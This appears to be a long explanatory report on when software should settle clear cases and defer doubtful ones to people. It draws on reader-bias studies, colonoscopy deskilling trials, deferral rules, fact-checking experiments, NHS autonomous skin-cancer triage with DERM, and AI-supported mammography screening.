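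*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same pattern when cancer was more common than usual. In this Swedish study, radiologists reread 758 mammograms from ordinary screening, half of them from women later diagnosed with cancer. The original radiologists had detected 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The new readers, who were not told about the high share of cancers, detected 81% and cleared 67%. The researchers think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to flag mammograms. The new readers also lacked earlier scans and patient histories, which may account for some of the extra false alarms.

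In both studies, readers who found more cancers also raised, or appeared to raise, more false alarms. This suggests that they wanted less evidence before acting, not that they were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues that supports this interpretation, in which the rarity of disease did not change how well radiologists distinguished sick patients from healthy ones overall.

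Demanding more evidence when few cases need action can be correct. If a warning sign is ten times as common among cases that need action as among the rest, a case with that sign has about a 34% chance of needing action when 5% of cases do, and about an 18% chance when 2.1% do. A reviewer who acts when the chance is at least 25% should act on the sign in the first situation but not in the second. Reviewers who seem inattentive may therefore be responding sensibly to the cases the cutoff has left them. They are making a mistake if they demand more evidence even though a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, or if they stop looking before they reach the sign.

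It is also uncertain how much a fall from 5% to 2.1% would matter. The large differences in the experiments come from comparing rare targets with very common ones. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers in the clinic from about 0.3% to 1%, a proportionally larger change, and thought it unlikely to affect their readers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy.

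The newest experiment, which used cases that a machine had actually deferred, found something close to the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw a set in which one kind made up 90% of the images. People did worse on whichever kind was common. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced set, 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth and 79% when only 10% were. Because most images in the unbalanced sets were of the common kind, overall accuracy fell from 75% in the balanced set to about 65% in the unbalanced ones.

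The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even split. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they began to doubt it and switched, and the longer the run, the more often the switch was wrong. Students do something similar in multiple-choice exams when the correct answer is "B" five times running. A reviewer with this habit, facing a band in which few cases need action, would raise too many false alarms but would not miss more real cases. The participants were lay people who got no feedback and knew nothing about galaxies, so they may have relied mainly on their expectations, whereas a radiologist knows that cancer is rare. The mix of cases appears to change people's judgement, but the direction of the change probably depends on what they expect to see.

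A cutoff can also make cases that need action more common among those sent to people, if software settles the low scores instead of the high ones. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated this for 99,489 Norwegian screening examinations, including 688 in which screening had detected cancer. If software cleared the lowest-scoring 55.4%, radiologists would not see 15 of the examinations with detected cancers. The examinations left for them would include about 15 detected cancers per 1,000, compared with about 7 per 1,000 in the full set. The Swedish evidence suggests that readers of such a list might find more of the cancers on it and raise more false alarms.

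Deferral based on confidence tends to have the same effect, because software's confidence is often lowest on the kinds of case that were rarest in its training data. Pesenti and colleagues tried three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with about 3% of the training images belonging to the rarer class. When the software deferred about 10% of all the images, it deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The concern about rarity therefore applies mainly to arrangements such as the American hospital's, which take the highest scorers out of the review band.

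### When people stop seeing the clear cases

People learn what an ordinary case looks like by handling many of them, and whether they were right by hearing how those cases turned out. If software settles the clear cases, reviewers see only doubtful ones. A new loan officer might never approve an easy application, and so have no ordinary cases to compare the hard ones with.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that clear cases and feedback help people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to a search task to try to reduce misses, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only adding short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. When a system decides the highest-scoring cases automatically, reviewers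 lose something like those bursts.

Recent clinical research on loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using such software for some procedures. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives their figures for procedures the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

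A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
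|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, who most closely match the Polish group, the Norwegian estimate after removal was an odds ratio of 0.93 (1 means no change), with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a range from 0.53 to 0.89. The ranges overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill, but the Norwegian range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker than the totals suggest, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

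Training with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with it did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But only six doctors took part, so differences in individual ability could easily produce such a result.

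None of this tests a cutoff, because a doctor using polyp software still examines every patient, including the clear cases. Under a cutoff she would not see the clear cases, which might erode her skill faster. It might also make her better at doubtful cases, since she would see little else.

Loss of practice could also compound where software chooses which cases to send based on the reviewers' accuracy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the ideal rule for such a system, which gives a case to the person whenever she is at least as likely as the software to be right. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of case. Under this rule, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets those cases. If her accuracy slips to 80%, the software keeps them, and she loses the practice that might have restored her skill. The system would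 not detect her recovery if she improved by other means because, as Mou and colleagues point out, it can measure her accuracy only on the cases it sends her.

That spiral is an inference from the rule, and the experiments by Mou and colleagues involved no loss of skill. They tested their method on simulated experts, whose accuracy drifted in ways meant to resemble tiredness and other short-term changes. They cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A reviewer's accuracy on a given day may therefore depend more on the hour than on a cutoff's effect on her skills over a year.

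### When nobody raises the case

Doctors at the American hospital were still allowed to propose patients who scored too low for a prompt, but to do so a doctor had to think of the patient, remember the programme and find time to write. For patients in the review band, she received a prompt with a form attached. The more prompts she had to answer, the less time she had to consider anyone else.

People do raise different names when asked about everyone, as the German doctors did when they reviewed full lists of their patients. A hospital that asked its doctors only about high scorers would probably have heard few of those names. But every doctor in that study had a full list, so the study cannot show how many patients they would have mentioned without being asked.

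The best evidence on missing prompts concerns cases that people were already looking at. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists reread the 758 mammograms at least six weeks later, this time with an AI system's score and its marks on suspicious areas. With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had previously missed. Across the two readings that each mammogram received, they changed a suspicious verdict to a clear one 168 times and a clear verdict to a suspicious one 6 times. Of the 168 changes to a clear verdict, 111 were correct, but 57 were for women who had cancer. Changes were more common where the signs of cancer were subtle.

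When the software could have flagged something but did not, radiologists often dropped their own suspicions. Clinicians behaved similarly when they undertreated the conditions on which the AI had deferred. But the comparison is imperfect, because the reading with AI always came second, and the software's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it was bound to pull readers towards flagging fewer of these women. The radiologists also saw a low score, which is a stronger signal than no score.

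A patient in the unprompted band may get even less consideration, because no image or form brings her to anyone's attention. If doctors used to propose patients freely and now mostly answer prompts, the cutoff has narrowed what they consider. But the prompts have only added patients if doctors rarely proposed anyone before. To tell which happened, a hospital would need to compare the number of unprompted referrals its doctors made before and after it introduced the score.

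## When does letting the machine settle clear cases make better use of human judgement?

The argument for selective automation depends partly on how people use the time it saves. They can spend longer on each remaining case, or have several people review it.

### Spreading the saved effort over fewer cases

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat automation as a problem of dividing up effort. An institution has a set of cases and a fixed budget of human effort, which could mean hours or the number of doctors who look at a case. It picks some cases to receive no human effort and divides the budget among the others. For a case x, g(x) is the machine's error and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort. The institution wants to minimise

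sum of g(x) over the automated cases + sum of f(x, k) over the cases left to people,

without spending more effort than the budget allows. To choose the automated cases, the researchers estimate how much error people would make on each case with their enlarged share of effort and subtract the machine's error. They automate the cases where this difference is largest.

An invented example shows where the gain comes from. A clinic has 200 clear scans and 100 hard ones, and enough staff for 300 readings. Doctors misread 2% of the clear scans and 10% of the hard ones, while the software misreads 1% and 15%.

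| Arrangement | Errors on clear scans | Errors on hard scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor reads every scan | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Software settles every scan | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Software settles clear scans, one doctor reads each hard one | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Software settles clear scans, three doctors vote on each hard one | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The software is worse than the doctors overall, but the clinic does best by automating two thirds of the scans. Most of the improvement comes from the extra readings. If the clinic cuts staff instead of adding readings, like Office C in the earlier loan example, errors fall only from 14 to 12. The example overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that the three doctors make mistakes independently, when real doctors often misread the same scans.

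Raghu and colleagues tried the approach on photographs of the retina. Doctors and an algorithm each judged whether a patient had diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, severely enough to need a specialist. Several doctors graded each photograph separately, and the study treated a verdict reached after discussion among doctors as the correct answer. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time, the algorithm about 4%, and the best mix of the two about 3.5%. Doctors were better than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, but their judgement could still reduce errors.

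No clinic ran this arrangement. The researchers simulated the extra effort using grades that doctors had already given without knowing that software would sort the photographs. The simulation therefore leaves out any reaction doctors might have to being handed a case, such as the missed treatments in the deferral experiment with clinicians. The researchers also appear to have used the same photographs to find the best share to automate and to measure the error, which tends to make the result look better than it is. However, sorting by the true errors of doctors and algorithm instead of predicted ones gave much larger gains, so better sorting could achieve more.

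### Comparing person and machine at each score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, offer a rule that an institution can apply with less information. Suppose an AI system gives each case a calibrated assessment x, the probability that the right answer is "yes". V(x) is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x. A machine deciding alone would answer "yes" when x is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. For the highest accuracy, the institution should automate a case whenever

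max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise send it to a person.

In an invented example with x = 0.95 and V(x) = 0.88, the machine alone would get 95 out of 100 cases right and people would get 88 right. Human review would add seven errors, so the institution should automate these cases. If x = 0.60 and V(x) = 0.72, the machine would get 60 right and people 72, so sending these cases to people would prevent 12 errors. A case with x = 0.05 is as clear as one with x = 0.95, because the machine can answer "no" and be right 95% of the time.

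Automation can improve accuracy only if people make mistakes when using the machine's advice. Someone who can see the machine's assessment could match its accuracy by copying its answer. If she weighed all the evidence perfectly, she would depart from that answer only with good reason, and V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x). Automation could then save time but not improve accuracy.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If people combine the AI's information with their own perfectly, automation is never the best choice. But if they count some evidence twice because they overlook how much the two overlap, automation becomes the best choice once the machine is capable enough. The machine only has to be better than the person when the overlap is severe, but it has to be better by a margin when the overlap is moderate.

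In their simplest argument, Muric and Minton assume a reviewer who never errs. V(x) is then 1 at every score, and the only reason to automate any decisions is that she doesn't have time to review every case.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 Americans from the online platform Prolific. Each participant judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, assessed each statement without using the internet, and the researchers calibrated its assessments against the known answers. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

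People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%). But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's assessment was 0.5, meaning it could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when its assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the researchers used those two values as the cutoffs for automation.

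In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) then used the measured curve to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, and tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement, in random order. The researchers registered the experiment in July, added a plan for the second stage on 30 August, and ran that stage in September.

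| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software settles clear cases, people see the AI's assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Software settles clear cases, people judge the rest without the assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three coarse AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
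| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. No single gap was significant at the 1% level, but a joint test of all the predictions gave a P value of 0.010, which suggests that the set was slightly off. The largest gap was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people.

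Automating the clear cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with having people judge every case with the machine's assessment in view, and by 1.6 points compared with the machine working alone. These figures are partly calculated, because participants saw only the statements left to people and the researchers filled in the machine's accuracy on the others.

Once software had settled the clear cases, showing people its assessments of the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Those assessments all lay between about a third and two thirds, too close to even odds to help a person much. Combining people's own estimates with the AI's would not have helped much either, since the best statistical formula the researchers could find reached 75.3%.

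Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements with an assessment of 1 than on those with an assessment of 0.5. This had little effect on the quality of their own information. The main problem was overconfidence, as 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's assessments correctly would have added only 0.1.

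If overconfidence causes the errors, an institution could try to reduce it instead of taking cases away from people. The researchers considered having the AI exaggerate its confidence to offset people's tendency to underrate it. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value, but only 73.3% once people had learned to discount them. Training might work better, but they did not test it.

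Agarwal and colleagues observed how people reacted, but they didn't test what happens when people can spend the saved time on harder cases. When software settled some statements and people saw the AI's assessment of the rest, they spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, compared with 45 seconds when they judged everything. They judged roughly 45% of the statements under that policy, so they spent about 44 seconds on each of those, no more than before. Raghu and colleagues simulated the extra effort, but their simulation didn't include people's reactions. Neither study shows what reviewers do when they know that software has sorted their cases and they have twice as long for each.

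### As the machine improves

This method sets the cutoffs at 0.33 and 0.69 based on how well people judge cases at each score, so a better model doesn't change them. But a better model gives fewer scores near 0.5 and more near 0 or 1, so the machine decides more cases.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The share of statements left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The gain in accuracy from leaving those statements to people, compared with full automation, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, because most of the remaining statements lay close to a cutoff, where people and machine are almost equally accurate. The number of errors prevented per 100 statements sent to people fell from about five to about three.

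Human coverage therefore shrinks by more than two thirds without anyone moving a cutoff. The American hospital sets its cutoffs by percentile, so its automatic band stays the same size however good or bad the software is. If an institution sets its cutoffs by probability instead, the size of the band can change, and the institution may not notice how few cases still reach its staff unless it counts them.

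Human review of every case can also begin to reduce accuracy as the machine improves. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's assessment of every statement would have been slightly more accurate than the machine alone (74.1% against 73.3%), but with GPT-5.6 Sol they would be less accurate (83.0% against 86.4%).

These results are calculated, and no new participants judged statements alongside the newer model. The calculations assume that people would respond to a 60% assessment from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o, and that they would be equally accurate on the statements each model is uncertain about. Statements that a model with web search is still uncertain about may be harder for people too, in which case human review would help even less. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer used for scoring was wrong or ambiguous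 in 12, so the model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

### What the rule takes for granted

The comparison between V(x) and max(x, 1 − x) is only as good as the machine's calibration. Suppose the software reports 0.95 for a group of cases in which it is right only 85% of the time. The institution will automate them, although a person who was right 88% of the time would have done better. (She might do worse than 88% if she saw the same misleading figure.)

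Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate their AI because they knew the right answer to every statement. They suggest that designers elsewhere calibrate theirs on a sample of past cases, and repeat this as conditions slowly change. That works if the outcome that matters eventually becomes known, but checking the American hospital's score against later costs would not have revealed its racial bias.

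A model's confidence may also be least informative when person and machine disagree. Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 expert players who worked with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. When players and AI disagreed, the models' reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide. A rule for choosing between person and machine needs reliable confidence in these cases, because when the two agree, the answer is the same whichever decides.

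Once an institution has automated a range of scores, it will find it hard to compare people with the machine in that range. It no longer sees how well people do on those cases, the limit that Mou and colleagues pointed out, and it also stops learning how well the machine does unless outcomes come to light in some other way. The systems in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) have this problem because they receive human feedback only on the cases they defer. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that expert evaluations must establish whether an automation rule is safe, even when the rule can automate as much as the institution wants. The institution therefore has to spend some of the effort that automation saves on checking the automated decisions.

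The rule also treats every error alike, but an institution can weight them differently. Raghu and colleagues multiply the machine's errors by a weight, λ, when people regard them as worse than human errors, perhaps because they are harder to spot and correct. In the invented case with x = 0.95 and V(x) = 0.88, the machine makes 5 errors per 100 and people make 12, so automation remains the better choice until a machine error counts as 2.4 times as bad as a human one.

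Raghu and colleagues argue that some cases are worth automating even with a very large λ, because the algorithm made no errors on the 44% of retinal photographs that their best method ranked as safest. But they found where this error-free group ended by checking the answers, which a clinic could not do in advance. On a second set of photographs with less reliable answers, two early mistakes in one of three trials cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. Seeing no errors also doesn't prove that the error rate is zero, since software that makes no mistakes on 300 photographs could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%.

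Agarwal and colleagues likewise allow a designer to replace accuracy with another measurable goal. For example, a lender could count a wrongful refusal as worse than a bad loan. An applicant's interest in having a person hear her case is harder to quantify. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some fields.

The rule also assumes that human skill stays constant. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in sessions that typically lasted under an hour, so they could not have detected a loss of skill over months of seeing only doubtful cases. They did account for what people infer when a case reaches them. Participants who judged the remaining statements without the AI's assessment knew that 57% of those statements were true, and their accuracy matched the prediction. The curve may be less reliable if an institution doesn't tell reviewers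 what kind of cases they are getting.

Workload can change how well people judge cases within a day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that human accuracy is constant, and cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds that each deferral has a bigger downside when reviewers already have a queue. Both papers suggest that the best cutoff depends on how busy and tired reviewers are, though most institutions would probably find a fixed cutoff easier to run and explain.

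It remains unclear whether results from lay fact-checkers apply to professionals. Without the AI, participants were right 68.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 65% they would have scored by answering "true" to everything. Experts should do better at many scores, which would narrow the range of cases worth automating. The expert players in Gor and colleagues' study used AI advice fairly well, passing up correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and following misleading ones in 1.7%. Together, the players and the AI did better than either did alone.

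But experts can also use advice badly. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their participants with professional radiologists in an earlier study, who did not overrate their own information but gave the AI too little weight. Either mistake can push V(x) below the machine's accuracy when the machine is confident. A hospital would have to measure the curve for its own doctors, since cutoffs from an online fact-checking task would be of very little use.

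Another experiment offers some evidence for letting the machine settle clear cases. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a rule accepted the AI's answer when its leading option was far enough ahead of the others, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. On one task, this rule was more accurate than any other form of support. But the researchers applied it to answers people had already given, and they present it only as a benchmark.

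### Cases that look alike

V(x) is an average over all the cases with the same score, and those cases may have little else in common. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of grouping in a model where a person decides which cases to hand to a machine and nobody reviews what the machine does. The person and the machine each have information the other lacks. For example, someone using an AI shopping agent knows her own preferences but not the market trends, while the agent has data on the trends but on only some of her preferences. She can't distinguish between cases that differ only in market trends, so she has to delegate all of them or none.

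In their worked example, the cases form a grid of 16 equally likely cells, each containing the right answer for that case. The person sees only the case's row, and the machine sees only its column. The penalty for an answer is the square of its distance from the right one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
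| Row D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Working alone, the person does best by giving the average of each row, with an average penalty of 204. A machine built for all 16 cases gives the average of each column, such as 14 in column 1. If the person keeps row C, where she is always right, and leaves rows A, B and D to the machine, the average penalty falls to 54.5. But including row C in the column averages raises the machine's answers, even though the machine never handles that row. If the designer leaves row C out, the machine's answer in column 1 is 5.33 and the penalty falls to 5.3.

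The redesigned machine would do worse than the original if it had to handle all 16 cases alone, with a penalty of 268 instead of 202. A product's accuracy across all cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on the cases it is given. Greenwood and colleagues also show that finding the best machine for such a team is computationally hard in general. A designer can repeatedly check which cases people hand over and rebuild the machine for those. This often works well in their simulations, but it can settle on a worse division of cases between people and machine than the best one possible.

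With a cutoff, the software sends cases to people instead. Greenwood and colleagues say their results would then concern how to train the person who receives the cases. This suggests training reviewers on the kinds of case they will get. However, the model leaves out practice and attention. Bursts of common targets improved detection in the search experiments, which suggests keeping some clear cases in the mix.

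Lookalike cases are a problem for the automation rule too, because a case that the software scores as clear may be unclear to a person with more information. Suppose a lender's software scores 100 applications at 0.95 and gets 95 of them right. Ten come with a letter that the software can't read, and four of the five errors are among those ten. A person who reads the letters would get nine of the ten right, but only 79 of the other 90, so V(0.95) is 0.88. The rule automates all 100. If the lender sent the ten applications with letters to a person and automated the other 90, it would get 98 right.

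Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can estimate V(x) separately for different kinds of case, which would show the advantage of doing so here. But the lender has to record which applications include a letter and let people decide enough of those applications to find out that people do better.

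## What happens in medical screening when AI clears patients without a clinician?

At the American hospital, software put the patients with the highest scores forward for extra care. In medical screening, software usually handles the lowest scores on its own, clearing people who appear healthy and leaving the rest to clinicians. If it clears someone by mistake, a disease is missed.

England's National Health Service (NHS) is expanding its use of DERM, an AI system that can discharge patients with suspected skin cancer without a clinician's involvement. DERM is made by the London company Skin Analytics, and 25 English trusts already use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East region will start using it from autumn 2026, which extends it to another 9 million people.

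According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, a GP who suspects cancer first refers the patient urgently. Trained staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic (magnifying) lens. DERM assigns the lesion to a type, or to the most serious type if it has features of several. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides what to do.

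A GP has therefore already looked at the lesion and found it worrying. When DERM labels it benign, the software closes the case without a specialist checking whether the GP was right.

### Results from two hospital sites

The most recent results come from the European dermatology congress that ended in Vienna on 3 October. HealthDay (2026) reports that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues studied 8,391 patients on an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites. HealthDay does not name the software, but it is almost certainly DERM. The article describes it as a Class III medical device, the highest class, and Skin Analytics says DERM is the only AI certified at that level for autonomous use.

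Patients could refuse to let the software decide, and 86% consented.

| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI classed as suitable for discharge | 37% | 32% |
| AI discharged, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Teledermatologists discharged | 24% | 25% |
| Remained for further care | 45% | 50% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, on the assumption that all the percentages refer to the same patients. If they do, exclusions removed about a sixth of the AI's proposed discharges at one site and more than a fifth at the other. Refusals could explain much of this reduction. If patients who refused were as likely as the others to have a benign lesion, refusals alone would have cut the AI's discharges to about 32% and 28% at the two sites.

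Thomas and colleagues estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face care, or about 20 minutes per patient, and increased clinical capacity by 62%. But the pathway replaced clinic visits with photographs as well as some doctors' decisions with software. Teledermatology, in which a dermatologist judges photographs remotely, makes only the first change, so the capacity figure overstates what the software contributed.

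The evidence on missed cancers is thin. False negatives were "rare", and the researchers identified no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up, but HealthDay gives neither a count nor the length of that follow-up. The length matters because a patient told that her lesion is harmless may wait a long time before having it checked again. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

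Short follow-up can make software look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the software flags 94 of them. If three of the six it cleared are diagnosed during the study, the researchers know of 97 cancers and calculate that the software found 97% of them, when it actually found 94% of all the cancers. A doctor who reviews every patient may find some of the missed cancers at once, but when the software clears patients without a doctor, the clinic has to wait for those cancers to appear.

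Stanciuc reports that, in Skin Analytics' own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. The 98% figure is more informative because, according to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a rule that cleared everybody would already be right 94% of the time. If the 98% figure holds, then for every 1,000 patients referred, DERM clears about one who has skin cancer.

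An average across all skin cancers can also hide differences between them. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a study by Skin Analytics' Helen Marsden and colleagues, who tested another of the company's products, DERM+, on 992 images of lesions that doctors had selected for biopsy. DERM+ detected all 102 squamous cell carcinomas but missed about 8 of 126 melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. Because the study included only lesions selected for biopsy, it doesn't show how DERM+ would perform among ordinary referrals.

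### When a dermatologist checks the AI's discharges

DERM can also run with a "second read", in which a clinician reviews its decisions. This shows what clinicians would do with the patients DERM would otherwise discharge automatically. According to NICE, second readers at two NHS trusts overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. Clinicians therefore had a large influence on what happened to these patients, which they lose when DERM runs autonomously.

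Most of the patients in those overturned decisions probably did not have cancer. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a second read raises that to around 98%. Among 1,000 referred patients, 60 of whom have cancer, the second read would find about two more cancers. NICE cites estimates of DERM's specificity, the share of people without cancer whom it correctly clears, from 42% to 73%. At 42%, DERM would mark about 400 of the 1,000 patients for discharge, and at 70%, about 660. Second readers would then keep between 160 and 330 of them in the pathway, or roughly 90 to 180 for each extra cancer found.

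That calculation combines figures from different studies, so it is only a rough estimate. People could still disagree about whether the second read is worthwhile. Skin Analytics charges £17 for one of its own dermatologists to review a case, so the reviews would cost around £4,000 to £6,000 per extra cancer found, not counting any further appointments or biopsies. Many people would consider that a reasonable price for finding a melanoma early, but the NHS is short of dermatologists, and the time they spend on second reads makes other patients wait longer.

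Overturning a discharge can also be right even when the patient has no cancer. DERM recognises only a limited set of benign lesions, and clinical experts told NICE that dermatologists would usually identify others. Some people on the urgent pathway have a painful inflammatory condition, which a dermatologist can diagnose and advise on treating at the first appointment. DERM would send them to the non-urgent queue. The experts doubted that the software would free much capacity if many patients just moved from one queue to another.

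Direct comparisons with doctors have given mixed results. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM detected 94% of cancers and teledermatologists detected 97%, and they correctly cleared similar shares of patients without cancer (73% and 72%). In another, DERM detected 96% of cancers and dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 94%, but DERM correctly cleared only 45% of patients without cancer, compared with 77% for the dermatologists. Neither study tested whether DERM and the doctors were equally good at detecting cancer. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but that doesn't show it is equally sensitive.

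NICE first proposed more research, then in May 2025 recommended DERM conditionally for three years while the NHS and the company collect evidence. NICE updated its evidence plan in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged. It wants accuracy to be monitored regularly, and it wants a clinician to review people with black or brown skin because few of them took part in the studies. In the two comparisons above, 1% and 0% of patients were Black.

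NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent and that a hospital should consider a second read when it first introduces DERM. Once there is "local confidence" in how staff use the system, which NHS England does not quantify, the hospital can let DERM discharge patients on its own. The hospital then no longer sees where doctors and DERM disagree, unless it keeps checking a sample of cases.

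Clinicians also still see the patients whom DERM cannot assess. Company data cited by NICE suggest that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, for example because hair obscures them or they are on the palms, soles or nails. Skin Analytics expects up to a third of urgent referrals in the South East to be discharged early, though Stanciuc notes that the same announcement also gives a figure of up to 40%. The sites in the Vienna study achieved 31% and 25%.

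### One breast screening reader or none

In AI-supported breast screening, the software may replace one of two human readers or both. Patients lose human review only when it replaces both, but news reports often group all AI-supported breast screening together.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

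The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

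AusDoc and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both describe this as a 12% reduction. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. The evidence is stronger that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers. epocrates reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard screening, and a specificity of 98.5% for both.

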